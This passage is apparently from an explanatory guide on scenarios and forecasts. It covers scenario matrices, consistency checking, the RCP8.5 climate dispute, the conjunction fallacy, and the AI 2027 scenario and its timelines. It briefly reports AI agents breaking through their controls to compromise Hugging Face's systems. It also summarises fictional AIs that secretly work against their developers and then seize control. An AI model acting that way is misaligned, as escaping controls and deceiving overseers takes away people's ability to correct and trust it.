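| Whether one company controls the best AI | 3 | 5 |
| State funding for the college | 4 | 2 |
| Number of 18-year-olds in 2030 | 4 | 1 |

The axes come from forces that are both important and uncertain. The number of 18-year-olds matters a great deal, but nearly all of them already live in the area, so it should be about the same in all four stories. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* uses the same test and calls such forces "critical uncertainties".

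In this example, the top two forces are the speed of AI progress and the speed of adoption. O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future*, an article from the technology publisher, suggests the same pair as the most obvious axes for AI and jobs. The planners take two extremes of each and get four combinations:

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Programming changes little, and graduates find jobs. | Firms use AI for routine code and hire fewer beginners. |
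| **Fast progress** | AI could do most of the work, but firms don't trust it yet. | Firms need few programmers, and graduates struggle. |

The planners still have to explain how each situation comes about. For fast progress with slow adoption, they might write that a faulty AI update shuts down several hospitals in 2027. Insurers then refuse to cover software that no person has checked, so firms keep hiring programmers to check it.

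They then work out the implications for the college. Doubling the courses pays off if adoption is slow but could be a costly mistake if progress and adoption are both fast. A short course that the college can cancel earns less in the best case but does tolerably in all four scenarios. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) calls choices of this kind "no-regret" strategies. Its list includes "Start small, build fast, scale what works" and investing in data governance. Advice this general would hold up in almost any set of scenarios, so these four do little to test it.

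Finally, the planners choose signposts, observable events that will show which scenario is unfolding or when they must revisit the plan. The college might watch the number of local job advertisements for beginners. But a single event can be ambiguous. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), a Wharton School guide for business leaders, opens with recent signals that often point in different directions. In one, AI agents broke through their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the college's matrix, that incident suggests fast progress, since weaker agents could not have done it, but it may also slow adoption by making employers more cautious.

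### What two axes leave out

Five forces with two extremes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the matrix has room for four. The college's planners still have to decide in each story whether one company controls the best AI, but they may do so without noticing. If they assume strong competition every time, the college will have no plan for a monopolist that triples its prices.

Other writers begin with different axes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses the speed of progress and whether a single actor dominates development. Each of its five scenarios has two endings, giving ten futures on a grid with four corners. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has five scenarios but rates them on six axes. In "Take-Off", capability and job displacement score high, while security, cooperation and distribution score low. A reader who saw only the speed of progress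 and adoption would miss most of what makes that scenario alarming.

Using more axes would reveal more, but three axes give eight stories and six give 64. Few people could keep so many in mind, just as few could choose among Whelpton's 27 population projections. O'Reilly instead recommends repeating the exercise with another pair of axes. That helps if the planners look for forces they missed the first time, but they may still overlook some combinations of the two pairs.

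The matrix can also mislead about probabilities. Its four equal boxes make the scenarios look equally likely, but the axes may be related. If better AI is easier to sell, fast progress will usually bring fast adoption, and the two scenarios that pair fast with slow will be less likely. The most likely outcome may be near the middle of the grid, which none of the scenarios describes.

### Checking combinations for consistency

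In morphological analysis, the analyst lists several factors, gives each a few possible states, and starts from all the combinations of those states. The analyst then checks every pair of states for conflicts and removes the combinations that make no sense. *Scenario types and techniques* treats this consistency checking as a separate task from generating ideas and combining them.

An analyst might start with three factors that have two states each: AI progress is fast or has stalled, one developer dominates or several compete, and the best models are free to download or closed. This gives eight combinations. If the analyst judges that one developer cannot stay dominant when anyone can download its best model, that rules out two. If the analyst also judges that a leader cannot keep its lead once progress stalls, because rivals catch up, that rules out one more and leaves five.

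Judging pairs saves more work in bigger problems. Five factors with three states each give 243 combinations but only 90 pairs to judge, and rejecting one pair removes 27 combinations. An analyst can also trace every missing combination to a particular judgment and dispute that judgment. Someone might object, for example, that a government could merge all its AI companies even if progress had stalled, which would return the sixth combination to the list.

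Checking pairs does not catch every conflict. A government might be able to afford any two of three programs but not all three. The check also depends on the analyst's knowledge, so an unfamiliar combination may look impossible only because nobody has thought of a way to produce it.

Cross-impact analysis, which Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon developed in the United States, adds probabilities. Experts estimate the chance of each event, and then how that chance would change if another event happened. An expert's estimates may conflict with each other. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that regulators will approve AI for diagnosis, and an 80% chance that, if they do, most hospitals will use it. The chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the overall chance that most hospitals will use it must be at least 40%. If the expert puts that overall chance at 30%, at least one of the three estimates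 must be wrong. The matrix method would not reveal the mistake, because it doesn't use probabilities.

### What a scenario can and cannot claim

Without giving a probability, a scenario writer can claim that the parts of the story are compatible, that a chain of causes could lead from the present to the outcome, and that a given plan would succeed or fail if events went that way. Critics can test each claim separately by looking for a contradiction, a missing cause or a mistake in the account of how the plan would work.

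Not every scenario makes all three claims. Bishop and colleagues distinguish scenarios that describe a future state, such as a day in someone's life in 2050, from those that describe a chain of events. The first kind may be coherent without explaining how the present leads to that state. They also observe that most methods offer little guidance on writing the story, even though the story has to supply the causes.

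Even a careful set of scenarios may pass the compatibility test only because its writers left something out. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe the emissions scenarios that climate modelers around the world will use for the next IPCC assessment. In all of them, climate change has no effect on the economy or society that produces the emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues left this effect out because other researchers will calculate the damage afterwards from the simulated climate, but they admit that the omission matters most in the scenarios with the most warming. A world that warms by more than 3°C without economic harm is not fully coherent, and climate damage might itself reduce emissions.

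A scenario's coherence doesn't show that it is likely. Each added detail can make the story easier to picture, but by the conjunction rule it can't make the story more probable. How vivid stories, such as the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, affect people's judgment is a separate question.

The writers also can't claim that their set covers the possibilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future may fall outside their range. Writers also have to choose which futures to include. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers that use scenarios to study new computing technology. They quote an earlier scholar's remark that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when the writers aim for objectivity. Some of the researchers they reviewed wrote scenarios to learn what people value or to provoke ethical reflection.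 A set written for those purposes doesn't have to cover the possibilities, but a planner who borrows it might assume that it covers them.

### Whether "plausible" is a vague probability

When scenario writers won't call a future likely, they usually call it plausible. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) defines "plausible" without mentioning probability. A future is possible if anyone can imagine it, even if it depends on knowledge nobody has yet. It is plausible if current knowledge of how the world works doesn't rule it out, and probable if it is likely to happen. An asteroid striking the Earth is therefore plausible, although Voros calls it a low-probability event.

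Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring". A large asteroid strike before 2100 would fail this test, but it could be plausible under a definition that doesn't depend on likelihood. Readers who don't know which definition the writers used can't tell whether "plausible" is a claim about probability.

The climate researchers treat a scenario as implausible if its likelihood is too low to matter for their purpose, but they do not say how low that is. They also require a causal path that fits current science. This requirement is more than a vague probability, because a critic can examine the path without estimating any probabilities. Even a likely outcome could fail it for a time, if people could see a trend but could not explain it.

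In practice, though, the choice of scenarios depends heavily on likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped the highest emissions pathway of the previous set because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies, and emissions had grown more slowly. These changes made the pathway less probable without making it self-contradictory or physically impossible, and at some point the researchers judged it too improbable to use. They also expect people to consider their highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, so they have roughly ranked the scenarios by probability while declining to give numbers.

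Shepherd (2019), in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate-change information*, offers a better reason to put plausibility first. Some climate models show stronger winter winds over Europe as the planet warms, and others show weaker ones. Averaging them gives a small change that may not be physically plausible. Shepherd would instead describe both possibilities as "storylines", or self-consistent physical accounts, and ask what each would mean for a particular decision. We don't know how the climate will respond, but there is one true answer, so in Shepherd's view any probability given to a response is a subjective degree of belief, unlike the chance of a wet winter in a known climate.

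This is a good argument against using the average, but a forecaster could give each storyline a 50% chance without losing any information. Shepherd regards the two approaches as compatible and shows how both fit into a network of causes and effects. Researchers can work out the consequences of each storyline first, and anyone willing to estimate its probability can do so later.

### The dispute over probabilities for emissions

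Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century, made with six computer models, and gave no probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios.

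IPCC (2007) summarizes the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. The argument for is that if experts do not provide probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably supply their own, without the methods experts use to control known biases. The argument against is that climate change involves deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on the right model of a system or on probabilities for its inputs. An expert's probability may then misrepresent what is known.

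Schneider's side is right that it is hard to decide without probabilities. Suppose a town could build a sea wall for $10 million that would prevent $100 million of damage, but only if emissions are high. Based on expected costs alone, the town should build the wall if the chance of high emissions is above 10%. Whether or not it builds, the town acts as though it had judged that chance to be above or below 10%.

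In 2001, climate scientists calculated their own probability range for future warming by treating 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. But the number of scenarios of each type depended on what the scenario writers had found worth exploring. If they had written ten more with high emissions, the calculated chance of severe warming would have risen without any change in the actual risk.

Grubler and Nakicenovic's side is right that expert probabilities can hide disagreement. If one expert's model gives high emissions a 4% chance and another's gives them 40%, the average of 22% favors building the wall. But the town would learn more from knowing that the decision depends on which model is right. Governments also use the scenarios, so a published probability of high emissions could lead them to adopt policies that cut emissions and make the probability wrong.

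Part of the dispute is about what should be given a probability. The chance that emissions will follow any exact curve for 75 years is practically zero, so it is more useful to estimate how likely total emissions are to exceed a certain amount. The story behind a curve needs a separate estimate because, as Van Vuuren and colleagues note, many different social and economic futures could produce similar emissions. Someone could reasonably give high emissions a 10% chance and the particular story in the high scenario a 1% chance.

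Several teams have since published probabilistic projections of emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest scenarios, find these projections valuable but say they depend on subjective choices that many researchers do not share. They still follow Grubler and Nakicenovic in giving no probabilities for their own scenarios, and they leave the question to later research.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

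RCP8.5 shows what can happen when users assign a probability to a scenario that was published without one. Researchers published it in 2011 as the highest of four pathways for climate models. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. In this pathway, carbon dioxide emissions triple by the end of the century, and coal use rises fivefold.

RCP8.5 was a baseline, a scenario without new efforts to limit emissions. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), the scenario's developers chose it to represent the high end of the baselines then available, at around the 90th percentile. Other baselines had much lower emissions. But energy modelers and climate scientists communicated poorly, and many users came to mistake RCP8.5 for a forecast, describing it as "business as usual", the most likely result if governments did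 nothing.

That 90th percentile was the pathway's position among published scenarios, so it did not mean there was a 10% chance of higher emissions. Still, it should have stopped people from calling the pathway typical. Many users overlooked this information even though it was available in 2011, so publishing a probability might not have prevented the mistake either.

Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the pathway, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel after oil runs short. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5, the worst case, as the most likely outcome. They argued that it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy became cheaper and coal use leveled off.

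Some climate scientists were unimpressed. A post on RealClimate (2020), a blog by climate scientists, accepted dropping the phrase "business as usual" but called the change "just not very substantive". It included climate scientist Gavin Schmidt's scale for judging such criticism by how much published work would need changing, from a sentence or two up to every paper. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed to the political context, noting that a newspaper opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather with a similar argument.

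How much a paper has to change depends on how it used RCP8.5. If researchers wrote that a glacier would melt under RCP8.5, that statement still holds, and they only need to remove the words "business as usual". If they presented damage under RCP8.5 as the damage to expect if nothing is done, their main result is too high. Mann's concern about misuse is reasonable, but it doesn't affect how likely the pathway was.

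Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 more directly later that year. According to a summary by TABLE, a research platform on food systems, they found that total historical emissions were within 1% of the pathway and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The first finding is weak evidence about 2100, because emissions pathways start from nearly the same place and take decades to separate. The second is a better reason to use RCP8.5 for studies of the next few decades, but it doesn't support the pathway's very high coal use in the late 21st century.

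### What the newest scenarios changed

The new set retires SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, as "implausible". Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, gives the final emissions, which the project released in September, and calculates the warming with a simple climate model:

| Scenario | Emissions | CO₂ from 2024 to 2100 (billion tons) | Warming in 2100 (5% to 95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
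| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then a rapid fall | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1 to 4.0) |
| Medium | Policies frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7 to 3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3 to 2.7) |
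| Low-to-negative | A later fall, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2 to 2.5) |
| Very low | As close to 1.5°C as plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1 to 2.5) |

SSP5-8.5 had 4.7°C of warming and about 7,600 billion tons over the same years, twice as much as the new high scenario. The designers also raised the bottom of the range, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as they do in the old lowest pathway. They dropped the baselines without climate policy, so every scenario now starts with some policy in place.

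The temperature ranges are conditional forecasts, so they include uncertainty about how the climate will respond to each pathway but not about future emissions. Retiring the old pathway therefore doesn't rule out the warming people associated with it. The World Climate Research Programme warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. For the same reason, the narrower spread of the new central figures, from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, doesn't mean scientists have become that much more certain about the future.

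President Trump responded in May 2026 by posting that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. His post treats RCP8.5 as a failed forecast, the same mistake users made when they called it business as usual. Some supporters of climate policy make this mistake for the opposite purpose when they credit policy and cheap technology with the whole drop of about 1.7°C from the old high pathway to the new medium one.

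Hausfather and colleagues estimate that only about 0.7°C of that drop is real progress. They compare the new medium scenario, at 2.8°C in its preliminary version, with the average of published baselines, at about 3.5°C. The remaining 1°C comes from measuring the drop against RCP8.5, which was never a likely baseline. Their estimate treats the average of a collection of scenarios as a guess at where the world was heading, which Grubler and Nakicenovic might have rejected. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know where it was heading. But two other organizations, one of them the IEA, independently published baseline estimates of 3.5°C and 3.6°C before the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, so 0.7°C is a reasonable figure.

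Users are now most likely to misread the medium scenario. Its designers describe it as a benchmark for measuring stronger or weaker policies, and say that nobody should consider it the most likely. But they have named their scenarios high, medium and low, as demographers did with their population variants, and many readers will again take the middle one for the best guess. The medium scenario would come true only if governments left their climate policies unchanged for 75 years, which few people would forecast if asked directly.

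## What happens when a scenario is read as a forecast

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Readers who check the steps one at a time will find each one likely, and may conclude that the ending is likely too. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

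The 11% belongs to the story exactly as written. Its ending can be more likely than that, because events may get there by another route. If the ending would still come about in 30% of the cases in which some step fails, its total probability is

0.11 + 0.89 × 0.30 = 0.38

A critic who multiplies the steps together and gives the ending 11% has therefore misread the scenario too, this time by underrating it.

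### Why detail convinces

An added detail can never raise a story's probability (the conjunction rule), but it often makes the story more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, attribute this to the shortcuts people use to judge probability, which don't follow that rule. People judge by how well a description fits their picture of a person or situation, or by how easily they can imagine it. In the best-known example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller" because the longer description sounds more like her.

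When a detail is added to a story about the future, it is often a cause of the predicted event. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay about research by Tversky and Kahneman, describes how they tested the effect of such a detail on 115 professional forecasters from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because the suspension has to happen in both cases.

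Hertwig and Gigerenzer object in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that people in such experiments may not be making a mistake about probability. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "believable" or "supported by what you have just told me", and in that sense the longer description of Linda is more probable. People break the rule much less often when they are asked how many of 100 such women are bank tellers.

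This is a good objection to the Linda problem, but a weaker one against the forecasters, who were professionals and gave numerical estimates. Tversky and Kahneman also ran a version in which the meaning of "probability" hardly mattered. People only had to choose a sequence of die rolls, and they would win $25 if it came up. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra roll added at the front, so it could never come up unless the shorter one did too. Most people still chose the longer sequence.

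Each analyst in the Poland experiment saw only one statement, so no single analyst broke the rule. Those who read about an invasion may have thought of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had overlooked. The two typical answers can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. If the overlooked danger was real, the detail about an invasion improved the judgment of the analysts who read it, and the other group's 0.14% was too low.

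The essay *Burdensome Details* warns that futurists could exploit the effect with "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". It adds that learning to spot the fallacy in side-by-side statements is of limited use. A published scenario doesn't come with a bare version of its ending for comparison, but readers can write one in a single sentence and estimate its probability before they read how the ending comes about.

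### Imagining one outcome, or several

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. In his results, published in 1978, each group rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

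Derek Koehler reviewed this and many similar experiments in 1991. He concluded that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily treat it as true. Meanwhile, they interpret the evidence in its favor and don't look for alternatives. Some of their added confidence in the outcome remains afterwards. The effect tends to shrink when people also have to explain a different outcome.

A set of several scenarios can mislead too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Each possibility came to seem more likely as the experts thought about it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The open-minded experts, who had otherwise made better forecasts, were more susceptible to this than the dogmatic ones, who dismissed scenarios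 that didn't fit their views.

If an expert ends a scenario exercise with a 70% chance that a province stays in its country and a 50% chance that it leaves, at least one number is too high. Scaling both down to total 100% gives 58% and 42%, which removes the contradiction but doesn't show which number the exercise inflated.

Other researchers have found benefits. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is often an improvement, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, as they were for the costs of energy technologies. But widening ranges that were already about right would make a forecaster less useful. Many of Schoemaker's subjects were management students, who may react differently from people making decisions in their own field.

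Phadnis and colleagues (2015) tested how scenarios affected freight transport experts' judgments of long-range investments. The experts came to favor an investment more after a scenario in which it would be useful, and less after one in which it would not. After several scenarios, they leaned towards flexible investments. The study did not find the general loss of confidence that earlier work had suggested. These results support using a set of scenarios to choose a plan, but they also mean that someone who presents only one scenario can steer the decision.

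Scenarios don't always help. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could worsen people's forecasts of product demand and the production decisions that depended on them.

Of these effects, the increase in confidence from imagining or explaining a single outcome has the broadest support, recurring across many experiments on different subjects. The conjunction effect also recurs, though its size depends heavily on the wording. The evidence on sets of scenarios comes from fewer studies, with small groups of field experts or with students, and the tasks differ so much that the results may not conflict. For example, someone who reads three scenarios can come away with a more realistic range for next year's sales and still overestimate how likely each scenario is.

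### A scenario that aimed at accuracy

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read AI scenario, shows how hard it is to keep scenarios and forecasts apart. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates programming in early 2027. China steals its AI model. OpenBrain's AIs then speed up AI research until, by the end of the year, they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. When warning signs suggest the AIs have goals of their own, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

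The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AIs gradually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and, with some luck, humans stay in charge.

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario. The team drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and feedback from over 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call it their best guess and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." They also say that it depicts one of many possible futures. On the website, they describe it as a "scenario forecast".

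Eli Lifland, another member of the team, explained this combination in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). For the main points, such as the timing and whether the AIs would share human goals, the team tried to write what it thought most likely, but it then had to fill in details that it considered unlikely. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AIs develop a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. At the time, many of the team were only close to 50% even on whether AIs that had taken over would kill everyone. The story presents all of this with the same confidence, so a reader can't tell the central claims from the added details.

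Lifland also points out that a story can be too ordinary. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. The most likely month-by-month story is therefore less eventful than the future will probably be. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may have needed more surprises, though each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

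The team wrote a second ending partly because, according to Lifland, it worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was. It also wanted to show what success would require, and tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem within a few months. It couldn't find one that seemed realistic. This failure is weak evidence that no such future exists, but it showed the writers which of their assumptions made success difficult.

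### The most likely year and the halfway year

Most people who saw the title took 2027 as the date by which the team expected superhuman AI. It was the team's modal year, meaning the single most likely one. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. These can be years apart when a distribution is skewed, as in this invented forecast for some AI milestone:

| Period | Chance of arrival | Running total |
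|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 75% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, but the median is mid-2029. A person with these beliefs can say that 2027 is the most likely year and also that the event has a 70% chance of happening later or never.

Forecasts of AI milestones are skewed because progress can't arrive before today but can be delayed for decades. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published their own distributions in August for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI to write code:

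| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's median is less than three years after the 10% date, but the 90% date is another 40 years later.

Skewed distributions cause a further problem for anyone who builds a story out of steps. Suppose a technology needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, and each independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. A writer who gives each breakthrough its most likely duration gets a story that lasts two years, which has a 36% chance of being right. There is a 48% chance that exactly one breakthrough is slow, which makes 11 years both the median and the most likely total.

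The same effect makes subtracting one median from another misleading. Lifland told AXRP that the medians for an automated coder and for an AI that beats top human experts at practically everything were three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years.

### How 2027 became a deadline

The date in the story was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland says the team kept the date partly because moving it by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. A date in a scenario is harder to revise than a probability in a forecast, because the writers must also change everything that happens around it. A scenario can therefore keep a date that its writers no longer consider the best single estimate.

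On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's introduction, explaining that they didn't know exactly when human-level AI would be built, that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. By then many readers had taken the title literally.

The confusion grew when the team published a new model with later dates. In January 2026, Lifland objected to reports in several newspapers and magazines in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some reports implied that the team had been confident about 2027, and some compared the old mode with a new median. Several attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. The headline in *Inc* read "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", although humanity ends in only one of the story's endings, and not until 2030.

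Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Comparing the new median with his earlier mode, 2027, exaggerated the delay to about three and a half years.

The AI Futures Project shares responsibility with the journalists, and admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. When a title names a year, readers see a point forecast before they reach the qualifications, and Lifland told AXRP that the title contributed to the focus on dates more than the team had anticipated.

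Since then the forecasts have moved closer to 2027 again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. By August his median was November 2027.

The largest revision came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Under their model, which was less than three months old, a speedup that large by November had a probability below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings. They now all expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to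 automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These new figures are conditional forecasts, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. A reader who ignores that condition will again misread them, this time as unconditional forecasts. They also rest heavily on one assessment, and outsiders can't check much of its evidence. The return to 2027 makes the scenario's timing look more reasonable, but that date is still a forecast.

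### Criticism of the model behind the story

*AI 2027* came with several technical supplements, including a statistical model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. The blogger titotal published a long critique of that model in June 2025. One target was a curve on which each doubling of task length, METR's measure of AI ability, takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings fit into

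5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On such a curve, AI can do tasks of any length after 50 months, whether it starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. The date therefore depends largely on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on the measured abilities of current AI.

Lifland accepts that titotal made some good points, and says the team adjusted the model in response. In July 2025 Lifland moved the median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of such corrections. But Lifland thinks the critique was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting, which can be worth trying even if the forecast has flaws. By August 2026 the team itself said that predictions based on task length had "huge weaknesses". It didn't know what task length would correspond to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate. The team now gives more weight to estimates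 of how much AI speeds up programmers.

The criticism did less damage to the story than it may seem, because the 2027 date was never calculated from the timing model. According to Lifland, the team worked on the model late in the project, and it mainly explained their reasoning. The date had come from Kokotajlo's judgment a year earlier. Correcting the model therefore removed only some of the support for the date. Readers who saw a detailed story linked to a technical supplement could easily have assumed that the date came from the model.

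### How events have compared

The writers hoped that concrete predictions would let people check later who was right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, began to do so in February, and the team updated the results in August. Todd added a comparison of revenue in October. Some of the results are:

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
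| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| The same, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

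For each quantity, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the story, so 50% means half as fast. In February the overall pace was about 65%, and by August it was 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined.

The result depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, but the mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. One measure also had two values, depending on the baseline. METR's task length at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

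The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research has been the least stable. In February and August it was well behind the story, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was when the story began. In November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues put the speedup five months ahead of the story. Some of that change may be real, but much of it comes from replacing one uncertain estimate with another.

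*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes how Kokotajlo uses these grades. He writes a detailed scenario, later checks whether events are roughly following it, and then shifts his expectations according to their speed. At 75% of the scenario's pace, he expected an automated coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. A scenario can legitimately be used in forecasting this way as long as events follow the same path. A single pace means less when revenue is far ahead of the scenario and Chinese politics has taken another direction.

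Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. It has predicted the speed of progress well, especially compared with forecasts of much less progress. Its writers also set it at the mode of a skewed distribution, so they thought events would probably run behind it. They should have expected roughly what has happened, with progress somewhat below 100% of the scenario's pace.

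The grades come from the team that wrote the scenario, and they cover programming scores, revenue and computing power, which are easier to predict because they can be extrapolated from earlier data. The claims that made the story famous, such as AIs secretly working against their developers and then taking control, mostly concern 2027 and later, and accurate revenue figures provide little evidence about them.

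### A scenario that is a recommendation

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", though the group considers it plausible enough to aim for.

*AI 2040* is a normative scenario, like the IEA's net-zero pathway. If superintelligence arrives in 2029, that won't mean the group predicted the date wrongly. Critics can instead ask whether the plan would work and whether governments could carry it out. One reader of the announcement objected that the story never considers a government takeover of the AI companies, which politicians might find simpler than the plan.

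The new title again includes a year, so people may quote 2040 as the group's forecast for superintelligence. But according to the announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted decisively.

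## How to choose among the three and combine them

A sound projection, forecast or scenario can still be the wrong tool for a decision. An insurer can't set a premium from a scenario, because the premium depends on how often customers will claim. A hospital choosing a backup generator may get little from a forecast, because the generator has to work in a long power cut whether the yearly chance of one is 2% or 4%. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it.

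### Five questions to ask first

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a long, stable data series? | Extrapolate it, with an error band | Rely on past cases, experts or scenarios |
| Are there comparable past cases? | Start a forecast from their base rate | Give wide ranges, or use scenarios |
| Does the user control the assumptions? | Make a projection for each option | Forecast the assumptions, or vary them |
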